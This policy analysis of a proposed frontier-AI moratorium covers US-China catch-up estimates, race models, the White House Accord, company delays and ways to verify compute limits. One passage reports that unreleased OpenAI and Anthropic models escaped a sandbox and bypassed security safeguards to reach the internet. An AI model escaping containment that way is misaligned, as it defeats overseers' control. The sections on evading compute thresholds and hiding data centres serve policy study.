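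How far behind a developer appears also depends on the tests used. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for its new model, Kimi K3. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, then tried the model on hacking tasks and found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A moratorium is meant to delay dangerous capabilities like hacking, so this result may matter more than the overall results on the 35 benchmarks.

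Even a good index is imprecise about a single model. Epoch AI scored Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, at 145, with an uncertainty range of 140 to 153. That range includes the scores of both Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142), from February of that year, and GPT-5.2 (152), from December, so it covers about ten months of American releases. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models, so they understate the lead of a company that keeps its best system to itself.

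People who follow the race closely give similar estimates. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at four to eight months, and Sacks put it at six to nine. According to gentic.news, Amodei predicted earlier in 2026 that China would match Anthropic's Mythos model within 12 months, which would make the lead about a year at most. Amodei thinks the gap between the leading American companies is rarely more than a few months.

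### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) divides a follower's progress into two parts. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion, the flow of methods and know-how from the leader, closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy and advances quickly. As it gets closer to a leader that has stopped, it has less to copy and slows down, until its progress comes only from its own research.

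If the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, the time the follower needs to draw level is

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, diffusion contributes four times as much.

To use the formula, one has to find u and δ. Gan assumes that the follower was keeping pace before the halt, so that the lead was neither growing nor shrinking. The lead in months is then G₀ / (a + δG₀), and dividing the catch-up time by it gives

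T* / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Lifland and colleagues guess that China would need about 12 months to catch up. With a six-month lead, the left side of the equation is 2, so u is about 3.9. Diffusion then accounts for 3.9 / 4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress at the start. δ is ln(4.9) / 12, or about 0.13, so diffusion closes roughly 13% of the remaining gap each month.

With these values, the follower slows down a great deal during the year:

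| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap, in months of full-speed progress | Follower's speed, compared with before the halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

A follower that kept its full speed would catch up after six months. This one has closed about two thirds of the gap by then and needs another six months to close the rest.

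The 80% is an inference from two judgments, the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time. It changes a lot when the lead changes:

| Lead | Catch-up time | u | Share of progress from diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 12 months | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.4 | 58% |

If the lead were only two and a half months, as the Asia Society's range suggests, China would take 12 months to catch up only if about 99% of its progress came from diffusion. That is hard to believe, because Chinese companies design and train very large models of their own. If the low estimates of the lead are right, China would therefore probably catch up in much less than a year.

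Gan also fits a fuller model in which compute grows and better AI models speed up research. In this model, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Its agreement with the simpler formula isn't independent evidence, because Gan fits both to the same two judgments.

At one extreme, a follower that could make no progress of its own would never catch a halted leader. *America First* comes close to this view, arguing that only the United States can produce a frontier model and asking whether the country could therefore slow AI progress alone.

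At the other extreme, two leading American companies may have similar compute and skill, so that neither needs to borrow from the other. If one halted alone with a three-month lead, Gan's equations imply that the other would catch up in about two and a half months. It would take less than three because it would have more compute than the leader had when covering the same ground. So a rival would catch up much sooner under a moratorium that left one big American company unbound than under one that left only China unbound.

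### How slowly a leader can go

A leader may also slow down without stopping. Under Gan's law, it stays ahead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If it moves more slowly, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader reaches the end of the takeoff period first.

In the example with a six-month lead, the follower's own research runs at about 20% of the leader's full speed. A leader that slowed to half speed would keep its lead indefinitely, but the gap would shrink towards 2.2 months of full-speed progress. If the leader later needed to stop completely, the follower would catch up in less than seven months instead of 12. A leader that slowed to 15% of full speed would lose its lead after about 21 months.

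In the fuller model, a leader can cut its capability research even further without being overtaken. The follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability. A leader that normally gives half its compute to capability research could cut that share to about 0.86% and never be overtaken. If it cut the share to 0.5%, the follower would pass it after about 20 months.

A leader that pauses can fall behind and still finish first. Gan describes a leader that waits for three years while the follower keeps training. The follower passes it, but then has nobody to copy from. The leader restarts with 64 times the compute it had when it stopped, and reaches the end of the takeoff period first, less than four months later. In the meantime, the follower would have had the most capable AI in the world, and a less careful follower could do a lot of harm with it.

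These results all depend on the follower's own research being weak. The 13% comes from fitting the model to the 12-month guess, so evidence about what Chinese developers can do alone tests both numbers.

### How much followers borrow

Whenever the Americans sped up, the Chinese did too, and the gap stayed within 14 months. This could be because Chinese companies depend on American research, but two countries doing research equally fast would produce the same pattern if one had started seven months late. The two explanations predict different results only if the leader stops its research or the copying stops.

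Compute gives a better test. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The Chinese company's own research would then run at about 53% of the American pace. A company would run at Gan's fitted 13% if it had only 1.7% of the leader's compute.

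Gan has tried stronger followers, keeping the lead at six months:

| Follower's own research, compared with the leader's | Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 months |

Parrack's figure falls between the last two rows, so it implies a catch-up time of about seven months. It also implies that the leader would have to keep about 14% of its compute on capability research to stay ahead, instead of 0.86%. The compute floors that Lifland and colleagues propose would leave 5%, which might not be enough.

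Progress also depends on how well a company uses its chips, and the available estimates suggest that Chinese companies use theirs better than American ones. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released four months earlier, is about 120 times as large, though Epoch AI calls that figure speculative. The two models scored within three points of each other. Moonshot could have come this close with so much less compute by finding better methods itself or by learning from American models.

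Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is the form of borrowing that American companies complain about most. It saves a follower much of the first developer's trial and error, but the follower no longer has better answers to train on once its model is as good as the original. Distillation therefore closely matches the diffusion in Gan's law.

In July 2026 Anthropic told American officials that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic sells the models that others copy and wants stricter export controls, so it has an interest in making this claim. War on the Rocks, which also worries about distillation, concedes that it would be hard to work out how much of China's progress distillation explains.

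Only one attempt has been made to cut off the supply of American models for distillation, and it was partial. In September 2025 Anthropic barred use of its models by companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms from China and other restricted regions, as Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf. The gap between American and Chinese models did not visibly widen afterwards. This is only weak evidence against a large role for distillation, because Chinese companies could still use other American models.

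Open weights seem to explain little of the Chinese position at the frontier. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in the same week as GPT-5. It scored 140 on Epoch AI's index, about ten points below GPT-5 and five below a Qwen model that Alibaba had released the month before, so Alibaba could not have caught up with the American frontier by downloading it. Open weights matter more for other developers. A developer with no research programme can download a Chinese model and be a few months behind the frontier, as long as Chinese companies keep releasing their weights.

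Someone who steals a model's weights closes the whole gap at once, instead of 13% of it a month as under Gan's law. Parrack therefore calls the American lead functionally illusory if China can take most of it overnight. The best existing model could still be stolen during a halt, and if China took it in the first week, the halted leader would have no lead left.

The evidence on compute suggests a catch-up time closer to seven months than 12. The case for a longer one depends on distillation and copied methods mattering more than anyone has yet been able to show. Parrack still thinks the United States has room to slow down, mainly because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run nine times as many copies. Parrack adds that careless speed can also cause delays, since failed training runs, forced pauses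 and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Running more copies would help the United States defend itself, but it would not make a dangerous Chinese system safer.

### What chip controls have done to an unwilling rival

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The controls resemble a partly enforced moratorium because they try to slow developers who have not agreed to slow down, and those developers have found ways around them.

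China's own chips can't yet make up the shortfall. Anthropic has cited an analysis in which Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to Anthropic, as reported by The Decoder, Chinese companies still stay close to the frontier by using smuggled chips, renting American chips in foreign data centres, and distilling American models.

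Smuggling, as alleged in the Megaspeed case, is illegal and hard to count. Renting chips abroad was legally exempt because the controls covered the export of chips, and a Chinese company that used chips in another country's data centre did not import any. War on the Rocks calls renting a real but limited outlet that can't match the scale of domestic data centres. It puts China's share of the world's high-end AI compute at 15%, compared with about three quarters for the United States.

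In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to act against both smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Since 19 November, a rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule closed the exemption about four years after the first controls.

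The rule may have a large effect. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to rented American chips. A company that objects to a rule has a reason to exaggerate the harm, and Moonshot may find other chips. But the report suggests that much of China's apparent catching up has depended on rented American chips.

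If losing the chips halved the speed of a follower's own research, Gan's simpler formula shows how much time a halted leader would gain. The table starts from a six-month lead and compares this with halving diffusion, which better security and a crackdown on distillation might do:

| | Catch-up time if 80% of progress comes from diffusion | Catch-up time if 25% does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new measures | 12 months | 7 months |
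| Own research halved | 16 months | 12 months |
| Diffusion halved | 16 months | 7.4 months |

Restricting chips gains four or five months in either case. Stopping distillation and theft gains as much only if followers borrow most of what they know. A government that doesn't know how much followers borrow should therefore restrict chips first, though securing model weights is still worthwhile because a single theft could wipe out the lead. The gains are smaller in Gan's fuller model, where halving diffusion adds about three months and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds one and a half.

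People disagree about whether the controls have worked. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. The Asia Society doubts that the United States can preserve a lead by denying China compute, because the gap narrowed while the controls were in force. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of holding its views on China on faith and ignoring contrary evidence.

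A narrowing gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, since it might have closed completely without them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of smuggling chips and stealing advances to keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. If those figures were right, smuggling and theft would shorten China's lag by about three years. But every recent measurement puts the gap at less than a year, so either smuggling and theft help China more than that or Chinese research is better than the figures assume.

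Export controls can also slow developers in the country that imposes them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with such controls. During those weeks, the controls restrained an American company, whether or not they also restrained Chinese ones.

The controls also don't affect how China divides the chips it has. In an older forecast, the AI Futures Project explained why a five-to-one American advantage in compute might give a lead of only three to six months. Both countries split their chips among many companies, and the lead depends on how much compute a single project has. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China's government put the country's whole 15% share into one project, that project would have about as much compute as Google. In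 Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

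## How rivals respond when only some developers are bound

A company whose main competitor stops under a moratorium might speed up to take the lead, or slow down if it was racing only because it expected everyone else to. Economists and philosophers have modelled this choice, and some companies had to make it in late 2026. Estimates of catch-up time, however, are mostly based on the assumption that developers outside a moratorium carry on as before.

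### Cutting safety to stay ahead

The formal argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

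Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and each thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster. If they can see each other's capability, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.3 before the follower could win by taking fewer precautions. A level of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the teams were equally capable, neither could take any precautions without letting the other win by taking fewer.

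Extra teams can make the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. The chance of disaster then rises from 67% to 83%.

Knowing more about teams' capabilities can also raise the risk of disaster. If two teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50% instead of 67%. Teams that can't tell they are closely matched don't drop all their precautions.

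Teams in this model choose only once, so none of them can react when a competitor holds back.

### Why companies race faster than they would jointly choose

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three equal companies that choose how fast to go through the takeoff period. Each spends 5% of its compute on safety and decides what share to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys all three. If they survive, every company is worth something, and one also wins a prize, which represents leadership of the industry. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize. A company a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins it 55% of the time, instead of a third.

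Now suppose one company considers a one-month delay. It would lose 0.25% of its expected value because its rewards would come later, and another 2.5% because its chance of winning the prize would fall. The delay would make a catastrophe less likely, but the company counts only a third of that benefit, because the rest goes to its two rivals. So it will wait only if the benefit to all three is at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. If a rule delayed all three by a month, each would lose only 0.25%, since one of them would still win the prize. The benefit needed to justify a delay is therefore 33 times as high for a company acting alone as it is under the rule.

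| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
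| Three companies under a common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The figures in the row for three racing companies are inputs. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's example and sets how strongly the prize attracts companies so that they choose 50%. The other rows show how behaviour changes from that starting point. Competition for the prize and indifference to rivals' losses reinforce each other. If companies still competed for the prize but took into account all the harm their own research could do, they would spend only 3.1% of their compute on capabilities.

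Gan finds that open publication would also slow the race. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. But foreign developers would get the findings too, so publication would undo much of what a country hoped to gain by protecting its lead.

### One restrained company among three

Gan then holds one company to a low research share and lets the other two respond. The last column below follows from Gan's formulas.

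| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if the same limit bound all three | Restrained company's chance of the prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 15% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |

In the first row, the rivals cut their research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. Most of the drop comes from the restrained company. If its rivals had not changed their behaviour, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so their response lowers it by only about four more percentage points.

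The same arithmetic suggests that wider coverage helps a good deal even when incomplete. If a moratorium held two of the three companies to 0.06% and the third stayed at 50%, the risk would be about 40%. If the third company were less careful and accounted for half the industry's hazard instead of a third, the risk would be about 51%.

When one of three developers is almost out of the race, the other two each have nearly an even chance of winning. They then have more to lose from a catastrophe, which gives them a selfish reason to slow down. But a little extra speed also changes the odds most when two rivals are closely matched, which gives them a reason to go faster.

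Which reason is stronger depends on the number of companies, N, and on how large the prize is relative to the basic value that each surviving company has whether or not it wins. If one company slows slightly in an even race, its rivals slow down when the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the basic value, and speed up when it is worth less. The threshold is zero with two companies, so the rival always slows, and it rises to 3 with three companies, 8 with four and 15 with five. Gan's example has three companies and a prize worth exactly three times the basic value, so a slight cut has no effect on the rivals and only a large one slows them. The United States has about five companies in the race. If one of them slowed slightly, the others would probably speed up a little unless the prize was worth more than 15 times the basic value.

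That alone would not make deep restraint harmful in this model. Even if both rivals responded to the first company's near-halt by putting 95% of their compute into research, the risk would be about 68%, still below 75%. This assumes each company adds its own share of the danger, whoever finishes first. If nearly all the danger came from whichever company finished first, one company's near-halt would remove much less of it, and the risk could rise if a less careful rival took the lead.

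Companies in Gan's model also choose one research share and keep it throughout takeoff, so they can't retaliate or make up for lost time. They earn nothing from customers during takeoff. The model doesn't work for someone who thinks the danger is small. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, companies would put more than 50% into research even with no prize to win, and the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%.

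### When two firms hold back without an agreement

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would keep to a safe pace without government help. In their model, the firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the most capable system stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

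Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each one's profits grow about 5 points a year faster. A firm that races instead of pacing while its rival's speed stays the same gains about 10 points. What the firms do depends on how these gains compare with the yearly chance of disaster from going beyond safety:

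- Below 5%, both firms prefer racing, and an agreement to hold back would collapse.
- Between 5% and 10%, both would rather hold back, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.
- Above 10%, a firm does better by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so all-out racing by both can't last.

The middle case is the stag hunt that Carlsmith describes between countries. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration of it, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed down. A temporary pause is therefore unlikely to benefit a firm unless it leads to lasting restraint.

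When pacing works, the leader may first wait while the follower continues at full speed, and the two settle into the safe pace only after they have drawn level. So a rival that carries on after the leader pauses has not necessarily refused to cooperate. But the leader has to give up its lead, which it will not do if safety has fallen too far behind. Companies might accept losing their lead, but an American government that wants to stay ahead of China probably would not.

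Secrecy makes pacing harder. Companies use new models internally before anyone outside knows how capable they are, so a firm could speed up and build a lasting lead before its rival noticed. In the example above, with future profits discounted at 15% a year, a 6% yearly chance of disaster can sustain pacing only if secret progress comes to light within about two years. If the chance is 5.2%, the progress has to come to light within about five months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting evaluators such as METR track their internal progress. That would help only if rivals learned enough from the evaluators to know the firm was keeping to the safe pace.

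*Racing to the Precipice* reached the opposite conclusion about information because its teams choose only once, so they can use news about a rival only to decide how many precautions to drop. Firms that keep adjusting can also use that news to check that the rival is holding back, and threaten to race if it isn't. Real companies keep adjusting, which favours openness, at least when the danger is great enough that they want to hold back.

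Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms and assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. If a pause lets researchers learn faster, pacing would be more attractive than their model implies.

### When a pause serves a country's interests

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues model competition between the two countries directly. In their model, the leader may pause while the follower races, both countries may pause, or both may race. In a fourth case, both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on trust.

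For two evenly matched countries, the formulas give the thresholds below. Each threshold is the harm from losing control of superintelligence, expressed as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

| | Cost at which a country pauses if its rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
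| Winner takes everything, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the benefit, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If both governments estimate the cost to be below the first figure in a row, they race. If both estimate it to be above the second, they pause without needing to trust each other. If their estimates fall between the two figures, each does what it expects the other to do. Uncertainty helps because a country that isn't sure extra speed will win the race has less reason to accept the danger.

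A country with a large lead will be much more willing to pause alone. If it has a 90% chance of winning, the 8.9 in the first row falls to about 1. So if China is catching up, the United States will probably become less willing to pause first.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing. They cite a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments have since set up. But American polls are weak evidence of how Chinese leaders see the danger. Trump also describes AI as a winner-take-all contest, and this framing raises the thresholds.

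Their model also assumes that countries choose only once whether to race or pause, and that the race ends when one country builds superintelligence. They acknowledge that the loser might still build its own, and that having more countries would probably make a moratorium less feasible.

### The White House Accord and competition law

The agreement that comes closest to a common rule among American companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, it asks each company for four layers of oversight:

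1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord sets no penalties and has no provisions on speed. In Gan's model, each company therefore still gains as much as before by going faster, so the accord doesn't slow the race.

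Better safety work could speed up the race. In Gan's model of three companies, if audits led each company to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the companies would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, because moving fast would be less dangerous. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4%. If safety research instead became more productive, faster racing would offset between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

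The rise to 75% is probably exaggerated, since it would leave no compute for customers, and real companies need the revenue. But a regulator that requires more safety work should still expect companies to offset some of the added safety by moving faster.

The accord might help more if its audits showed each company how far its rivals' unreleased models had advanced. Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that this would make mutual restraint easier to maintain. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find.

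A promise to slow down would also have to comply with competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A law firm that Gan cites says the companies' plan to meet regularly and set safety standards may already raise antitrust concerns. American law gives some protection to joint research and standard-setting. Courts judge qualifying arrangements by a "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits instead of treating them as automatically illegal.

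Nobody has established whether a joint limit on research would pass that test. It would delay better products, but in Gan's model it would also free compute to serve today's customers. Gan thinks the law should distinguish limits on research from agreements about prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. This uncertainty is one reason companies ask the government to set the pace. Two companies that independently decide to delay training are in a much safer legal position than two that agree to do so. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't need an agreement either, as long as they can observe each other well.

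### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind did

OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic delayed training in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet. The two reports may concern the same episode. Either way, OpenAI was responding to its own model, not to a competitor's restraint. The incident also shows that an unreleased model can be dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's model of secrecy includes danger only from models in public use.

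In September several AI leaders said they were willing to go slower. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing its development, possibly alongside other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. A few days earlier, a researcher had resigned, accusing both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing. After Amodei called for a slowdown, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed work but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026)). These statements committed the companies to little, and none set a date or a limit.

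Within hours of Anthropic announcing its six-week delay on 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. In the essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human abilities grow. OpenAI also proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

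Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the essay's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, interprets the proposal as setting no limits at all. That may be too harsh, because a requirement to show safeguards could delay a model if an independent party judged whether they were sufficient. But neither principle commits OpenAI to delay any particular model. Google DeepMind does not appear to have responded publicly to Anthropic's delay.

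OpenAI answered the delay with a policy proposal, and there is no sign yet that any competitor has matched the delay or sped up to exploit it. Only a few days have passed, and outsiders can't see when rivals start their training runs. The models also give little reason to expect rivals to react strongly to a six-week delay. In Gan's model, arriving six weeks after two evenly matched rivals lowers a company's chance of winning the prize only from 33% to 31%. If the delay sets Anthropic back by only two or three days, as Lifland estimates for dangerous capabilities, the odds hardly change.

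Amodei regards the delay as a significant concession, but METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss, which may make it easier for another company to delay its own training.

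Amodei expects competition for recruits to lead rivals to copy good behaviour, an effect that none of these models includes. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

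Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to race. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Hiring pressure probably works best for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a safety policy. A company that slows down loses part of its lead, so rivals will be less eager to copy that just to win a few recruits.

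## Evasion, detection and what happens when the moratorium ends

Companies and governments that are willing to hold back need some assurance that their rivals are holding back too. That assurance gets harder to provide the longer a moratorium lasts, because developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, and smaller projects are harder to find. If the moratorium ends, developers might then advance faster than they would have without it.

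### Why compute thresholds lose force

A ban on large training runs works only while nobody can build a dangerous model with a smaller one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all came to want to. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Barnett who warned of an indefinite pause.)

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train today. Developers could build one with 10²⁴ after a little over six years at the slower rate, or after about 20 months at the faster rate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares plans for international agreements whose limits span the same range, from 10²⁴ to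 10²⁷ operations. Each time a regulator lowered the threshold to keep up, more companies and universities would come under the rules.

Spreading a training run over several sites also weakens a threshold. Developers usually train a large model in one data centre or a few, because the chips must exchange a lot of data. Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centres, and researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. Developers might eventually train one model across many sites, each too small for inspectors to watch. Regulators could respond by monitoring smaller sites, limiting the memory of unmonitored ones, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers. Barnett warns that monitoring smaller sites would be more intrusive, and that a capable government might evade the internet providers' checks.

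A threshold on pretraining doesn't cover improvements developers make after the main training run, through post-training or by letting the model reason for longer about each problem. MIRI's draft treaty has a separate limit of 10²³ operations for post-training, but limiting how people run a finished model is much harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few.

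A developer also cannot prove that it has deleted a dangerous model. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Barnett therefore thinks preventing the training of such models is far easier than containing them afterwards. This counts against Bostrom's idea of waiting to pause until AGI exists, since inspectors would then have to control a model that a few chips can run.

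Barnett expects that to restrain AI for more than a few months, governments would need to restrict some research. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI today, so inspectors could interview them regularly, and other countries might notice if several disappeared into a secret project. Interviews would be much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

### What inspectors could check

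Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars. They want monitoring to make cheating far harder, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. Most of the technology they discuss needed years of further work, but they think inspections with physical access to data centres could often replace it.

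| Method | What inspectors could learn | What they could miss | When it could start, as judged in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry, physical counts and cameras | Whether declared chips are still where the owner says | Chips that nobody declared | Almost at once |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Chips sold before tracking began | Fairly soon, since fewer than 20 factories make them |
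| Limits on data links between groups of chips | Whether chips could take part in a large training run while they serve customers | Training methods that need less communication | Soon, with modest changes to existing equipment |
| Re-running part of a declared job | Whether chips did the work that the owner reported | Work on undeclared chips | After building a data centre that both sides trust |
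| Secure chips that report their location or activity | The same facts, without inspectors on site | Tampering by a very capable government | In two years or more |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether a secret project exists | Small projects with few staff | At once |

With several of these methods, a data centre could account for enough of its chips' time to show that too few unexplained hours remain for a banned training run. How complete the account must be depends on the threshold. A site with 10,000 H100 chips has about 7.3 million chip-hours a month. If inspectors can confirm 95% of them, about 365,000 remain unexplained. At the speed MIRI's draft assumes, those hours are enough for a run of just over 10²⁴ operations, which the draft would ban, but only about a thousandth of a run of 10²⁷.

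AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need no new technology for a slowdown. Under its proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and could read their messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. The inspectors could check rules that nobody can enforce by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

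The obvious objection is that inspectors would learn trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that these already leak, because employees change jobs and governments can steal what they want. But if followers still have much to learn, inspections would give them more to copy and shorten the leader's lead. The United States would then lose more than China, and might insist on a less revealing arrangement.

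Checking compliance with limits on research takes more than access to data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to do it, covering secret projects, known high-risk organisations, declared chips and the spread of dangerous knowledge. It ranks these methods by informal judgments of their costs and benefits.

### Finding what nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors must stop monitored chips from doing banned work, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds fall.

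The other two tasks concern chips that inspectors know about, and each has a crude last resort. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site. Governments can halt production of new chips, because TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns, and only three companies make the fast memory they need.

No such last resort exists for an undiscovered site. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images, but much smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings. In the one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government hides its sites, nobody can rule out a secret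 site with as many as 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

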